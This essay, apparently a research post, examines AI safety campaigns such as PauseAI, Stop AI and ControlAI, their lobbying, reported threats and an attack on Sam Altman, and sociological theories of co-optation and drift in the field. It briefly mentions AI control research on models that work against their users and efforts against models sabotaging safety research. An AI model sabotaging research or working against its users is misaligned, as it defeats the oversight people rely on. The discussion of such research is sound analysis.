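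Stop AI came out of a dispute over civil disobedience, which Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter wanted to use when they were involved in PauseAI. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. The two founded Stop AI in 2024 and protested at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. Reichstadter also went on hunger strike outside Anthropic, and in December 2025 he went to jail for allegedly defying a court order to stay away from OpenAI. By then Stop AI had removed both founders. In April 2026 it had five co-leaders.

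ControlAI, founded in October 2023, is a professional lobbying organisation that wants an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its staff write to legislators, brief those who agree to meet, and ask them to sign a statement. It had fewer than 15 employees in 2025. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimate that $50 million a year would give them about a 10% chance of achieving the ban and $500 million about 30%, though they admit these figures are mostly gut feeling. ControlAI isn't set up to take small donations and asks individual donors to consider giving $100,000 or more.

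By May 2026, 125 British legislators had signed ControlAI's statement. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, calls this one of the fastest such campaigns in recent British history. The two disclose that they belong to a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded. Their total includes members of the House of Lords and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Only about 46 were MPs, and the campaign compares less well when only MPs are counted.

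| Campaign | MPs | Period | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 months | 35 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature law | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |

ControlAI still did well, given that it had about three people working on Parliament, no contacts, and an unfamiliar subject. In Canada, one employee with no policy experience briefed 89 legislators in about half a year, and parliamentary hearings followed.

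The British signatures have also led to a bill to prohibit the development and use of superintelligence, which Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, introduced on 8 September 2026. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to back it, but the government refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A peer who had signed the letter also submitted a written question about what the government was discussing with other countries on international rules for superintelligence. The reply of 28 September described cooperation on research and testing, said existing regulators should oversee most AI where people use it, and did not mention a ban (UK Parliament, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

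On 23 September, US legislators introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a government department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill has not become law.

### The OpenAI lockdown and the attack on Sam Altman

In November 2025, Kirchner allegedly assaulted another of Stop AI's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. On 21 November, callers told police that he had threatened to go to OpenAI's San Francisco offices and "murder people". OpenAI told its employees to stay inside. Techdirt quotes a member of OpenAI's security team telling staff there was no sign of an active threat.

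Stop AI's members had found Kirchner's home unlocked and empty that morning. In a public statement, reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, they said they had warned the security teams of the large AI companies and feared he might be a danger to himself or others. They also addressed him directly, saying they cared about him and he hadn't yet done anything he couldn't come back from. PauseAI US condemned violence and threats of violence. Kirchner was still missing the following April.

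On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break in. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years. PauseAI said none explicitly called for violence, though one from December 2025 read "it's time to actually act". Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when he heard it would. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

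Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows both groups critically, told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody advocates violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, thought it wrong to blame such acts on the existence of campaign groups, and said ignoring people's concerns can also feed resentment. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's co-leaders, argued that the attack made nonviolent organising more important because organising gives people something else to do.

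Two incidents are too few to decide between these views. If Weiss-Blatt's argument is right, it also applies to far more people than the campaigners, since the heads of several AI companies have signed a statement about the risk of extinction.

The incidents show how little discipline a loose organisation can impose. Both groups prohibited violence and removed people who wouldn't accept their rules, but this protected the groups more than it protected anyone else. After Elmore expelled Kirchner and Reichstadter, they founded a more confrontational group. Once Kirchner left that group, nobody in the movement could discipline him. Someone expelled from a trade union that controls hiring can lose his job, whereas someone expelled from PauseAI loses little more than a chat account. Stricter membership rules would not have affected Moreno-Gama, who never joined.

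Even an employer has limited control over a campaigner. The Center for AI Safety parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after little more than two weeks because clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want AI development shut down. He kept campaigning through his own organisations.

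### Persuading officials or mobilising the public

AI safety advocates have mostly worked through private contact with officials and companies. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this approach with parts of President Biden's 2023 order on AI, the British testing institute and some requirements in the European Union's AI Act. But President Trump rescinded the order, and the EU has moved to weaken and delay its law. Officials can quietly withdraw concessions they made in private because few voters will notice.

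People who favour a mass movement think private persuasion can't compete with the industry's money. Leading the Future, a group of political committees backed by investors and AI executives, claimed in early 2026 to have raised $140 million. Alex McCoy, who works for the campaign group Humans First, argues in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that AI safety will never match this unless it allies with groups that have voters. Some campaigners draw a similar lesson from SB 1047, the California safety-testing bill. Its supporters kept its demands modest, but most large developers fought it anyway.

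The climate movement is the usual model for these campaigns. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, says the movement's many groups could use different tactics because they all wanted to slow global warming. Radicals sometimes helped moderates. Insulate Britain's roadblocks, for example, were unpopular but drew attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then won policy changes. Rogers sees no equally clear goal that unites screenwriters, people who live near data centres and people who fear extinction, though she thinks they might find one if they met regularly.

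Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, prefers the example of the British campaign against slavery, which changed public opinion even though slavery was deeply embedded in the economy. That campaign took twenty years to end the slave trade and about three more decades to abolish slavery, which is longer than campaigners who expect superhuman AI within a few years think they have.

### Leicht's case against building a movement

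Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks that a deliberately built movement would probably do more harm than good. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), he argues that movements need simple, lasting demands, while good AI policy keeps changing. A campaign for a pause at GPT-4's level of ability would already be out of date. Campaigners also can't tell whether they are winning, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Road safety campaigners, by contrast, can count deaths and use the figures to decide when to switch from seat belts to speed limits. Leicht expects that supporters would drift towards easier causes, such as jobs or dislike of large companies, and that the movement would follow them.

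Leicht also thinks an organised campaign would make existing public support less credible. In 2025, 99 US senators voted against a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. Leicht believes they did so because the public opposition looked genuine. If AI safety funders had been organising it, the industry could have dismissed it as bought. Because outsiders know little about the field, he expects them to judge its experts by its worst protesters. He prefers separate groups with narrow concerns, such as Encode, which campaigns on behalf of young people.

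Part of this has come true. After the attack on Altman, reporters questioned PauseAI about a man it barely knew. Other people's causes have also drawn crowds onto the streets. Extinction Rebellion and a new group called Pull The Plug led hundreds of people through London on 5 December 2026 (Mills, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, 2026). Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright and environmental damage among its reasons for marching, but not extinction. However, other people built this movement for their own reasons rather than taking it from AI safety campaigners, and they would probably have built it whatever Leicht's readers decided.

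Leicht's claim that AI safety has no single goal as ambitious as leaving the European Union is now much less convincing. The British and American bills both propose to ban superintelligence outright, a demand that is easy to put on a placard. But legislators would still have to define superintelligence, and their definition could go out of date as quickly as the thresholds he criticises.

### Alfour's "Spectre" and the dispute over funding

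ControlAI's strategy rests on the belief that most politicians have never heard the case for a ban. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the strategy, says in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026) that experts warned him not to mention extinction or binding rules because politicians would find them too extreme. He ignored the warning, and 112 legislators signed in little more than a year.

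The "Spectre" in Alfour's title is a habit that he thinks has shaped the field. Whenever someone becomes worried about extinction, he argues, the community offers them a respectable alternative to telling the public. An investor can put money into Anthropic. An engineer can join a company's safety team or, if they dislike the conflict of interest, work for an evaluator. A policy specialist can join a think tank that avoids the subject, and a philanthropist can fund any of these. Alfour accepts that each choice is defensible on its own but says that together they left the public and politicians uninformed for ten years.

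The pattern Alfour describes is close to Boggs's corporativism, in that skilled people settle into existing institutions. Alfour doesn't mention Boggs and is less charitable than he is, attributing much of the pattern to self-interest and a wish for status.

His evidence drew immediate objections. One commenter counted 35 of the House of Commons' 650 MPs among the signatories, and noted that 33 had signed a motion about chatbots that same month. The commenter looked up five of the 35 and found that only one, Ben Lake, had spoken about superintelligence. Another thought it would take far more persuasion to pass a law that stops people from making money than to get a vague statement signed. LessWrong's Oliver Habryka accused ControlAI of misleading people in an earlier campaign against deepfakes, which Alfour denied.

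The signatures have since proved more useful than the first commenter expected. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) reports that Lake planned to call for limits on superintelligence in an October debate, and other supporters wrote or endorsed Sobel's bill. But this doesn't show that the evaluators and safety teams Alfour criticises were wasting their time. The same commenter pointed out that Lake's speech relied heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, an evaluator. ControlAI's statement is also milder than its aim, as it proposes binding regulation of the most powerful systems but doesn't mention a ban.

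Alfour says that when he was raising money, people repeatedly asked why he didn't pursue a less direct project instead. He believes funding has gone to approaches that avoid alienating friends in a community "intertwined with AI companies". He names no funder, but other campaigners accuse Coefficient Giving of avoiding pause groups to protect Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic gives that accusation some basis.

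Coefficient Giving does not seem to have answered the accusation publicly. Leicht offers a reason for its behaviour other than protecting developers. He urges funders to avoid movement-building because any link could discredit their other grantees, and he says officials in the Trump administration already watch where AI safety money goes. A funder might also doubt that pause campaigns work, as Alfour's commenters did. Tax may matter to some donors too, since gifts to ControlAI aren't deductible in Britain or the United States.

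A funder protecting Anthropic and a funder protecting its own reputation would both turn PauseAI down, so refusals alone can't show which motive a funder has. A funder protecting Anthropic would also refuse a quiet, respectable research group that wanted binding limits on developers, but a funder worried only about its reputation would have little reason to.

### Public concern and the size of the campaigns

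AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of American adults held that view, while only 8% thought development was too slow. In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, cited in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, which would be nearly 200 million adults.

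The campaigns are tiny by comparison. Stop the AI Race, a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. About two dozen came to a rally of the same name in September (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). PauseAI drew around 1,000 people on 21 November, according to Mills, and its Swedish branch drew several hundred in Stockholm two weeks later (Techkoll, 2026, *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen*).

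Support for ControlAI shrinks quickly as it asks more of people. When Miotti and colleagues wrote their plan, the group had 180,000 email subscribers. About 30,000 supporters had contacted a legislator, 2,000 were willing to give five minutes a week, and dozens had come to an event.

Part of the explanation is that people can share a worry without finding it urgent. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, cited by Transformer, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. Another explanation, from Elmore, is that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Alliances with other causes may be the quickest way to attract more people. Stop the AI Race partnered with a nurses' union and climate groups in a national walkout on 20 October 2026, according to Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*.

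### Do the campaigns show spontaneism?

The campaigns to pause AI development mostly don't fit Boggs's patterns. People who lobby legislators and march on company offices don't distrust politics, and their divisions are mostly about substance. PauseAI and Stop AI split over whether to break the law. ControlAI talks only about extinction because it thinks a general dislike of AI produces weak laws, while PauseAI US welcomes anyone who accepts its proposals, whatever their reasons. The groups can also cooperate. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, spoke at the March protest in San Francisco, and Stop AI took part.

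Like Turin's councils, the campaigns have not turned wide sympathy into organised support. Their youth only partly explains this, since the Turin movement rose and collapsed within about two years and PauseAI is already three and a half years old. But PauseAI's latest rallies were far larger than most earlier protests, whereas Turin's councils were shrinking by the end.

The campaigns make sense in principle as a remedy for the researchers' own failure to coordinate. Researchers at rival companies kept going partly because each expected the others to. The March protesters asked every chief executive to promise to pause if all the others did too, so no company would have to pause until everyone had agreed. A treaty would go further, because it would bind researchers without requiring them to organise, and nobody would have to rely on a competitor's promise.

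The campaigns still need the researchers to speak publicly. Miotti and colleagues say politicians find it strange when an expert who fears the end of humanity signs one statement and then goes quiet. They also say many people at AI companies talk about extinction at Bay Area parties but not in public. It is too early to tell whether the campaigns can change that, or whether the legislators who signed a statement would vote against their own party for a ban.

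## Where the comparison with voluntary movements fails

Apart from the pause campaigns, AI safety looks more like a profession than a movement. Its members are paid salaries, they never had assemblies of their own, and they want to prevent a catastrophe more than they want to live differently. Any of these differences could make the workers' councils a poor guide to AI safety. Other theories of how organisations change might also explain its history better than Boggs's does.

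### Is AI safety prefigurative?

Boggs saw the councils as working samples of a socialist society. Gordon (2017), in *Prefigurative Politics between Ethical Practice and Absent Promise*, points out that people who talk about prefigurative politics conflate two meanings of "ends". An end can be something valuable in itself, such as making decisions as equals, or it can be a future result. A group can start treating its members as equals today, but AI safety researchers mainly want a catastrophe not to happen, which is a future result they can't put into practice now.

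Raekstad (2018), in *Revolutionary practice and prefigurative politics*, distinguishes three senses of prefiguration. The oldest comes from early Christian writers, who thought Moses prefigured Christ, although nobody could have known this until Christ came. Boggs's sense is much broader and covers a movement's culture and daily life as well as its decisions. Raekstad prefers a narrow sense that he traces to arguments among socialists and anarchists in the 1870s. In this sense, a movement is prefigurative if its organisations already use the structures of deliberation and decision-making that it wants for the future society.

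The narrow sense gives a usable test, which is whether a group makes its own decisions the way it thinks society should make decisions about AI. Most research groups fail the test because they have no agreed view of how society should decide. ControlAI has one, since it wants elected legislatures to ban superintelligence, but no electorate chose the people who devised its strategy.

The field's habits of reasoning are prefigurative in Boggs's broad sense. Many people on LessWrong try to argue the way they think everyone should, by saying what would change their minds and assuming that opponents mean well. They value these habits for their own sake and also hope that people who reason better will handle AI better.

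Richard Ngo argues in *What just happened?* that assuming good faith did real damage. People gave powerful figures the benefit of the doubt for years, so the community never established openly who was fooling themselves and who was lying. His remedy, which is also prefigurative, is for people to act as if they were choosing for many others as well as themselves, partly because others will copy them. Anyone who took this advice would find it harder to justify racing "because we're the good guys".

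Responsible scaling policies fit the narrow sense of prefiguration best. Holden Karnofsky hoped that regulators would copy practices the companies had already tested, so a company with such a policy would already follow the rule it wanted for everyone. Anthropic's 2023 policy roughly fit this description. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends stricter safeguards for the whole industry than it plans for itself. Asking for a rule that binds everyone while declining to follow it alone isn't dishonest, but it is ordinary politics rather than prefigurative politics.

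Breines (1980), in *Community and Organization*, called ordinary politics of this kind "strategic", meaning that people build organisations to win power and use it to change society. By this definition, AI safety is overwhelmingly strategic. But *Can Prefigurative Politics Replace Political Strategy?* argues, from Smucker's experience of Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest camp in New York, that a strategic movement can have prefigurative parts. His example is the lunch-counter sit-ins of the American civil rights movement, in which protesters acted out the desegregated society they wanted as part of a plan to win it. In March 2026, campaigners asked AI companies to pledge to pause if all the others did. Such a pledge could work in a similar way by giving governments a small working model of a treaty.

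The objection still weakens the comparison somewhat. For workers who wanted to govern themselves, losing control of their councils was itself the defeat. AI safety researchers could lose every internal argument to one authoritarian laboratory and still get what they wanted if the laboratory prevented the catastrophe. Jacobinism is therefore a decline for AI safety only if concentrated control makes a catastrophe more likely, or if it is one of the harms the group set out to prevent. Many people in the field believe one or the other, but they have to argue for it, whereas Boggs could assume that Jacobinism was a decline.

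### A movement without assemblies

None of the AI cases meets the test for Jacobinism, mainly because AI safety never had elected assemblies like the soviets.

A company can speak in a movement's name even if the movement has no assembly to take over. Ngo's example is Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, which announced that it was time "to tackle alignment directly". Anthropic had to invent a general-purpose assistant before it had anything to align, and Ngo finds it absurd that the company described building Claude's predecessor as alignment work. He now thinks that the phrase "alignment research" is too corrupted to rally people around and that "AI safety" is mainly useful as the name of a social circle.

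Using a movement's name doesn't take decisions away from anyone. But without assemblies, the movement also can't disown people who use its name. Russian workers could vote against the Bolsheviks until June 1918, and in many towns they did. AI safety researchers have never been able to vote on whether a company represents them, so they can only say individually that it doesn't.

One commenter on *What just happened?* thought the field's real problem was that it has no "boss of AI safety". People want a leader, the commenter argued, so they copy whatever the highest-status researchers are doing. The commenter's example was Redwood Research's work on AI control, which means using models safely even if they might be working against their users. Redwood had particular reasons for this work, but many junior researchers took it up without understanding them and, in the commenter's view, largely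 wasted their time.

The same commenter imagined merging METR, Redwood, Apollo, Epoch, FAR AI and several others into one organisation, whose head would settle questions such as how adversarial to be towards AI companies. The commenter wasn't sure this would be an improvement. The merger might well reduce the copying, but it would also create the central body that AI safety has lacked, and whoever captured that body could redirect most of the independent field at once. Ngo, by contrast, thinks no existing institution is reliable enough to judge the field, so individuals should ask for honest public discussion of what went wrong and use the answers to decide whom to work for and whom to fund.

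### Salaries, shares and secrecy

Pay separates AI safety researchers from members of voluntary movements less than it seems. The German machine workers Boggs described earned wages from the firms they worked in, and voluntary movements have had paid staff for decades. According to *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization*, an annotated university reading list, the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald were writing about professional activists and movement careers in 1973.

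Share ownership is a bigger difference. Fiat's workers didn't own Fiat, whereas an employee with shares in an AI company gets richer as the company grows, even if she thinks the growth is dangerous.

Holding back can also hurt the people who do it. In the comments on *What just happened?*, a researcher at the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague described a retreat in early 2023. The group could see that language models would do better with space to write out their thoughts, and it had other easy ideas for making them more capable. It published none of this and continued its theoretical work. The researcher said the group got almost no credit for its restraint and had trouble keeping people and raising money, though its funding improved in 2026.

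Another commenter replied that he could probably earn ten times as much by working on capabilities, but would rather not die. The Prague researcher accepted that some people can keep making that choice but thought most can't. On this account, hardly anyone knowingly trades safety for money. People's beliefs shift until the better-paid work seems harmless or even helpful. If so, an employee who has been absorbed may sincerely say she has simply learned more about AI.

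Many Anthropic employees can't sell most of their shares until spring 2027. If fear of losing money has kept some of them quiet, public criticism should increase after they sell. If their beliefs have shifted, or they agreed with the company all along, selling should make little difference.

Research can stay secret even without signed agreements. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which works on supervising AI at tasks that people find hard to check, wrote in the same discussion that the team now publishes less. Some of the work is too routine to write up, and some would reveal how Anthropic trains its models. Some makes models more valuable, so publishing it would mean arguing with colleagues who care more about winning the commercial race. An outsider judging whether the team still challenges the company would therefore see less of its work each year, even if nobody has told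 its members to keep quiet.

### Leaving and starting again

People have always left voluntary movements to start rival ones, so dissatisfied safety researchers' ability to find another job or start an organisation sets them apart from a worker in Turin less than it seems to. Ghaziani and Kretschmer (2019), in *Infighting and Insurrection*, describe how the National Organization for Women, an American feminist group, decided in its early years to support abortion rights. Conservative members from Ohio walked out of the conference and later formed the Women's Equity Action League, which women who were uncomfortable with the issue could join instead.

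Voluntary movements and AI safety communities differ in how a new organisation affects the old one's cause. A second women's group could pursue equality in its own way without making the first group's work much harder. When safety researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, they added a competitor to a race that many of them already thought was too fast. Their departure eased a disagreement inside OpenAI but intensified the race, which was a worse problem. Boggs has no category for this because the councils he described never split into competing factories.

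People who leave an organization also tend to get more attention than people who never joined. Ngo and many others admire Daniel Kokotajlo for the way he left OpenAI. The Prague researcher pointed out that a more far-sighted Kokotajlo might never have joined, and then hardly anyone would have listened to him. As a result, the field's best-known examples of integrity tend to be people who first did something they later regretted or opposed.

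People may stay even when they are free to leave. Ngo wrote in 2026 that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's move to the frontier of AI capabilities. He suspects that they got used to each small step. They may also have thought the move was right, or those who would have objected may have already gone to work elsewhere. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that the members who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, so it loses the people most likely to complain. This would make corporativism easier for an employer to achieve than it was in Germany, because the employer wouldn't need to win over its strongest critics.

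### Telling learning from drift

A socialist council that gave up workers' control had plainly given up its aim, whereas a research group that drops a method may have found that the method doesn't work. Losing money over a change of mind is a good sign of sincerity, but it doesn't show that evidence caused the change.

*What just happened?* proposes that people publicly state the beliefs on which their decisions depend. If one of those beliefs turns out to be false, they should say so, and if their reasons change, they should announce that too. Ngo wants individuals to do this, because nobody feels responsible for a group statement. His proposal can be turned into a procedure for outsiders:

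1. Write down the person's aim and the belief that connected their work to it.
2. Work out what evidence would have counted against the belief, using what they said at the time where possible.
3. Check whether that evidence arrived, and whether it came before or after they changed course.
4. See what they did next. Someone who has learned says so and changes whatever the belief supported. Someone who has drifted carries on and finds another reason.
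5. Ask whether a person with the same evidence and nothing to gain would have done the same.

The argument about "overhangs" is a good test case. Some safety researchers worried that chips would pile up faster than people learned to use them, so that a later breakthrough could run on all of them at once and AI would improve dangerously quickly. They wanted a gradual transition, and concluded that it was safer to make progress now, while there was less hardware to exploit. The argument depended on the belief that something else, usually the supply of chips, would limit progress later.

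Hardly anyone seems to have said in advance what would refute this. A huge increase in the supply of chips would clearly count against it, and so would AI that could speed up its own development through better software alone. Ngo thinks the increase in chips has largely happened, and cites figures showing that AI investment accounted for 39% of real growth in the American economy in the first nine months of 2025. Many safety researchers now also take the software possibility seriously, though Ngo doesn't expect it.

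The procedure gives different results for different people who used the argument. Sam Altman told OpenAI staff in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress would reduce the overhang, and later planned to raise enormous sums to build chip factories. He kept the conclusion while working to undermine the premise, which counts as drift unless he never believed the argument. Paul Christiano was still making a version of the argument in 2023, after he had left OpenAI. Ngo says he now takes rapid progress from software alone seriously, in talks and writing that are not public. If he has dropped the old argument only in private, he has learned something, but the people who relied on it have not benefited.

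The head of Anthropic's oversight team publicly called the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect". They stayed at Anthropic, but they had other reasons for their work, such as making each generation of models less likely to sabotage safety research. The procedure would have to examine those reasons separately. That is its main weakness, since a clever person can always produce another reason. It works best when people write their reasons down before they need them.

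### Michels's iron law and Breines's reply

The sociologist Robert Michels, who had studied the German socialists before the First World War, summed up his "iron law of oligarchy" as "Who says organization, says oligarchy", quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Iron law of oligarchy*. A large party can't make every decision in a meeting, so it appoints officials. They learn how to run things and make useful contacts, while the members lose the habit of deciding and come to depend on them. Eventually the officials care more about preserving the organisation than about its original purpose.

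Boggs's Jacobinism requires an outside party and usually a crisis. Michels would expect power to concentrate in a successful organisation without a crisis or a takeover. To distinguish the two, someone could follow a group that began democratically and see whether fewer people made its decisions as it grew. Few AI safety groups are suitable for this test, because most had a handful of people in charge from the start.

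Michels also believed that ordinary members want to be led, which fits the junior researchers who copied Redwood. But he expected leaders to cling to their positions, whereas the commenter who described the copying thought the most respected researchers would much rather do their own research than lead anyone.

Breines wrote about the American New Left, particularly Students for a Democratic Society, which split and collapsed in 1969 when it seemed to be at its strongest. Most commentators blamed the collapse on its dislike of organisation. Breines replied that its members understood the danger Michels had described and tried to avoid it by doing without permanent leaders and central control. In her view, they "chose to fail" by the usual political standards because they cared as much about how people took part as about winning. She also doubted that a stronger organisation could have saved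 them.

If Breines is right, some of what Boggs calls spontaneism was a deliberate choice. What members said at the time could show whether it was. Breines quotes a letter-writer in the students' weekly newspaper who insisted that their organisation "is and should be a movement", and she reports that most of those who debated the question doubted that any national organisation could represent the movement democratically. But her defence is hard to refute, because almost any defeat can be described as a refusal to win on other people's terms. Her defence would also be of little use to AI safety. Students could value a democratic meeting even if the war in Vietnam continued, but a group that exists to prevent human extinction can't count a failure as a partial success because the group was well run.

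### Selznick on co-optation

The sociologist Philip Selznick developed his theory of co-optation in a 1949 book on the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and ran farm programmes in the American South. The agency needed support from powerful local farming interests, so it gave them a part in its work, and they then changed its policies to suit themselves. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) credits the book with inspiring scholars to study organisations as places where interest groups fight for control.

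Selznick distinguished two kinds of co-optation. In formal co-optation, an institution publicly gives outsiders a role and some of the responsibility but keeps the power. In informal co-optation, it quietly gives power to groups strong enough to hurt it.

Boggs's skilled workers got a say because employers needed their skills, and the firm's purpose stayed the same. Selznick would expect concessions to go to groups that can cause trouble, and a strong enough group to change the institution. One can test which account fits by comparing what companies have given to people whose skills they need with what they have given to people who could cause them trouble.

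The AI record mostly supports Selznick. METR has expertise that Anthropic values, but it got desks and the right to publish, with no power to delay a model. The American government had far more means of hurting OpenAI, and it got the company to slow the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's employees got their chief executive back in 2023 by threatening to leave together, when the company both needed and feared them. This suggests that experts get a say over direction only when they are prepared to withdraw their expertise.

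Selznick's theory can explain why a company offers safety researchers a role, but it is less helpful for explaining what they come to believe. A researcher who accepts a role may go on objecting for years, and Boggs's corporativism describes what happens if she stops objecting.

### Goal displacement

An organisation has to survive to pursue its original goal, but survival can gradually replace that goal. Sociologists call this goal displacement, and Michels treated it as close to inevitable. Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash disagreed in an influential 1966 article, arguing that movement organisations change in several directions depending on their members, rivals and sources of funding.

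The article grew out of a class Zald taught in 1963. Ash chose the exam because she considered herself too lazy to write a paper, but her answer was so good that Zald suggested they write one together. In *Now We Are Almost Fifty!* (2012), Garner (Ash's later name) and Zald recall that the class discussed organisations that disappeared, merged or split, and some that became more radical or more democratic.

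Boggs described only ways of declining, so his scheme can't account for the last two outcomes. MIRI and METR have both arguably moved in the direction he left out. MIRI went from technical research to asking for an international halt, and METR tightened its rules on industry money just as more of it became available. A theory that allows for such changes has an advantage over Boggs's.

The two theories also predict different timing. Goal displacement attributes a group's demands to its need to survive, so they should change when its income changes, whereas under Boggs's corporativism they should change after the group wins a role inside an institution. Anthropic's employees may soon give large sums to groups that have no role at the company. If those groups then stop calling for limits on AI development, goal displacement will explain the change better than corporativism. If they take the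 money and keep calling for limits, while groups with access to the company stop, corporativism will look like the better explanation.

### Regulatory capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule that favours existing companies may be worth a lot to each of them while costing each member of the public very little, so the companies try harder to influence it than the public does. Regulators also depend on companies for information and sometimes for their next job.

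Capture can happen to an organisation that never opposed the industry, whereas corporativism describes people who once contested the industry's direction and then stopped. Capture is therefore the better theory for government bodies such as the American CAISI, which was never part of a movement. Captured rules should also burden small companies and newcomers most, while a corporativist settlement could leave every company's costs much the same.

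Evaluators' careers would be useful evidence. If people who later took jobs at a company had written softer reports about it than colleagues who stayed, that would point to capture. Corporativism would show up as a change in what the whole team demanded, including members with no plans to leave. The British institute's critical report on an Anthropic model counts against capture, but a single report can't rule out a milder bias in the institute's choice of questions.

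Capture explains how overseers behave, but little about why people join AI safety, leave it or quarrel within it. It can therefore replace Boggs's patterns for only part of the field.

### Pessimization

Ngo uses "pessimization" for a group's tendency to bring about the opposite of what it wants. Sometimes the group does this itself, for example because its members would lose status or purpose if they succeeded. More often it helps other people do it. Early AI safety advocates convinced many people that superhuman AI would be enormously important but gave them little to do about it, and some of those people went on to build AI. Transformer likewise says the warnings that now motivate AI's opponents also inspired Altman to found OpenAI.

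In the comments on *What just happened?*, Ngo imagines a group that tries to prevent the First World War by describing how terrible modern weapons will be. Governments are impressed and set up weapons departments. Some of the group's leaders join these departments to make targeting more accurate, hoping to spare civilians. The weapons become so good that they attract heavy investment, and soon nobody can tell which members of the group are still trying to prevent a war.

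Pessimization is a stronger charge than any of Boggs's, because it implies that the world would have been safer if the movement had never existed. The movements he describes mostly ended with workers roughly where they had started, though Fascism and the Bolshevik dictatorship were worse outcomes. Landau-Taylor (2025) makes much the same accusation in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, claiming that the people who fear AI have only accelerated it and are likely to do so again.

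The LessWrong post *Pessimization is just ordinary failure* replies that no special concept is needed. Activists work on hard problems against determined opponents, so they sometimes make costly mistakes, and opportunists borrow their slogans. Sometimes activists have little effect but look responsible because they were close to the events. The post also objects that Ngo compares real movements with imaginary ones that never make mistakes, and suggests comparing them with whatever would have taken their place. It argues that without AI safety, the people thinking about advanced AI would have been optimists who might not have noticed the danger until too late.

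Ngo accepted that people could use the word "pessimization" as a weapon against anyone who tries something difficult. He also said that if he failed to specify its mechanisms more precisely, that should count against the idea. That is a fair standard, and he hasn't met it yet. The word describes a result that several causes could produce, including each of Boggs's patterns.

The idea adds the question of what would have happened otherwise. The best available comparison is with AI developers that had no roots in AI safety. If those developers were only months away from building chatbots on their own, the safety researchers who got there first did limited harm, but if they were years away, Ngo's charge is much more serious. The comparison would have to use the period before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because afterward every developer could see that a chatbot was worth building.
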